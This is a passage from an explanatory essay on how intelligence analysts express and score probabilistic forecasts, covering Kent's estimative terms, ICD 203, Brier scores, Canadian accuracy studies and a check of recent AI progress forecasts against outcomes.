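In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, often regarded as the founder of modern intelligence analysis, had helped write the estimate. A State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant, and was startled to hear 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

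Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, proposed a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 |

Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban phrases like "serious possibility". Colleagues he called "poets" objected that the scale gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of getting everyone to agree on a strict vocabulary. Wark's survey of how people understood such terms, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on many others.

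The same confusion arose in 1961, when the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant that the chances were not very good, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

The current American standard is *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. It gives two sets of terms and strongly discourages analysts from mixing them.

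| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

In the worked estimate, "likely" would cover 56%, 72% and 79%, so readers need the number as well as the word to tell whether the analyst counted the newsletter.

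#### Confidence is a separate matter

ICD 203 also lets analysts state how confident they are in the basis for a judgement. This confidence depends on things like the quality of their sources. They must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst can have high confidence in a probability of 50%, such as the probability that a coin will land heads.

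The standard does not define high, moderate or low confidence. In a 2019 paper, NIU, the American intelligence agencies' university, found that agencies used different criteria and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". It gives the example that it makes no sense to call an invasion "almost certain" while having low confidence in that judgement. If the evidence is that weak, the probability should be less extreme.

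One way to make confidence more definite is to say how far new evidence could plausibly move the estimate. For the worked example, the analyst might write:

*It is likely (72%) that the developer's models improved at least 1.5 times as fast in 2026 as in 2024–25. Confidence is low, because the estimate rests on one model's score and one test of freelance work. If the next model falls back to the old trend, the estimate will drop to about 39%.*

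The last figure assumes that such a result is a quarter as likely if progress has sped up as if it has not, so the result would change the odds of a speed-up from 18:7 to 4.5:7. Publishing this figure in advance makes it harder for the analyst to explain away a disappointing result. Under ICD 203, analysts should similarly name the signs that would alter a judgement and explain any change from earlier reports.

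### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

Every year American intelligence agencies publish their view of the main threats to the country. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gives AI a section of its own. These are some of the section's claims:

| Claim | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Militaries have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting | Records of those conflicts |
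| AI's impact on all industries "will increase during the coming years" | Almost nothing, because the claim has no measure or end date |
| AI has the potential to help design weapons | Almost nothing |
| China is the most capable competitor | Better models from a third country |
| China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 | Evidence about China's goals, but not its failure to lead in 2030 |

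The AI section contains no probability terms or confidence levels, although "probably" and "almost certainly" appear elsewhere in the document. Claims about the past or present may not need a probability, but the section also omits how far China trails, how fast either country is improving and what developers may have but haven't released. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agencies think the American lead is three months or three years.

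The same document is much more specific about missiles. It projects that the number able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. People with the right data will be able to tell if that forecast turns out to be badly wrong.

The agencies offer policymakers more information in classified form, so they may have more precise, unpublished estimates of AI. Changes between the public editions are also hard to interpret. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), AI is far more prominent than in the previous two years, but AI-made disinformation no longer appears. Readers can't tell whether the agencies now consider disinformation less dangerous or omitted it for another reason.

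The agencies could write a testable version without revealing any secrets. For example, they could write, "The best released Chinese model will likely trail the best released American model by less than six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2027." A second sentence could give their confidence and the reasons for it. Anyone could then check the forecast against public data. The probability here is invented.

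### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, the squared-error measure described earlier, also works for an analyst's forecasts. A forecast with probability f scores (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not. These are the scores for several answers to the question in the worked example:

| Forecast | Score if progress sped up by half | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
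| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 72% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 79% | 0.04 | 0.62 |

If progress did speed up by half, the analyst who counted the same evidence twice gets the better score, so one result can't show which method is better. Over many similar questions, if the event happens 72% of the time, forecasts of 72% will average a score of 0.202 and forecasts of 79% will average 0.207. It would take about 660 independent forecasts for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

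American intelligence agencies have used Brier scores on a large scale. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes competitions they sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university groups predicted hundreds of events, and the most accurate group won. Some scorers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so scores from different sources are not always comparable.

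#### The Canadian record

The best evidence on working intelligence analysts comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a government unit made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and two outside experts judged the outcomes.

In 94% of cases, the forecast gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share that occurred, would have scored 0.24. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

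These results leave out some vague forecasts, which could make the analysts look better than they were. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words like "could" or "might" and had no number. Of those with numbers, about 20% had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too imprecise. When Mandel and Barnes counted each forecast without a number as 50%, the score worsened only to 0.097. The problem would probably be worse for AI, because developers keep private much of the data needed to check whether a forecast was right.

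The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The best simple correction would have changed a 75% forecast to 90%. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy this correction without first checking their own records. In their 2017 follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they scored 2,013 forecasts and again found good accuracy but too little confidence.

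Mandel and Tetlock suspect that training makes underconfidence worse, because agencies constantly warn analysts about overconfidence and almost never about underconfidence. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, so most couldn't tell whether their analysts are overconfident or underconfident.

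### How recent AI forecasts have turned out

Forecasts about AI rarely come with probabilities, but we can check some of them against what happened. The first three forecasts in this table come from the slow and fast scenarios of early 2025.

| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario: AI struggles with problems that take people more than a few hours | METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026 | Too slow |
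| Slow scenario: gains stay limited to neat tasks with clear answers | The best score on real freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year | Too slow |
| Fast scenario: models stop growing, so developers don't need a single giant data centre | Anthropic's Mythos was larger than its predecessors, and the power record for one site kept doubling every ten months | Wrong about the method |
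| Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.15–1.3 in 2026 | METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI | Too slow |
| Extrapolation of METR's 80% time horizons to research work | Naam's figure for OpenAI's agents was 16 minutes, 33 times shorter | Too fast |
| Jie Tang of Z.ai: a Chinese model on a par with Mythos by the end of 2026 | Still awaited in early December | Undecided |

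Forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests, but they expected too much when they assumed that agents would soon do ordinary research just as reliably. The slow scenario's first claim looks more accurate for real work, since OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. The gap in the fifth row also exists partly because the two measures define task length differently.

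The sample is small and unrepresentative, and the results are not independent. If AI progress sped up in 2026, everyone who had assumed a steady pace would have been wrong at the same time. The three forecasts that were too slow may therefore reflect one shared mistake, which makes them weak evidence about whether the next forecasts will also be too slow.

None of the six forecasts came with a probability, so they have no Brier scores. A forecast that is still open has the same problem. The two scenarios' author had "a hard time imagining" AGI before the end of 2028, even on the fast path, unless several things went unusually well. AGI here means AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. If "a hard time imagining" meant a 1% chance, the forecast will score 0.98 if AGI arrives before the end of 2028 and 0.0001 if it doesn't. If it meant 15%, the scores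 will be 0.72 and 0.02.
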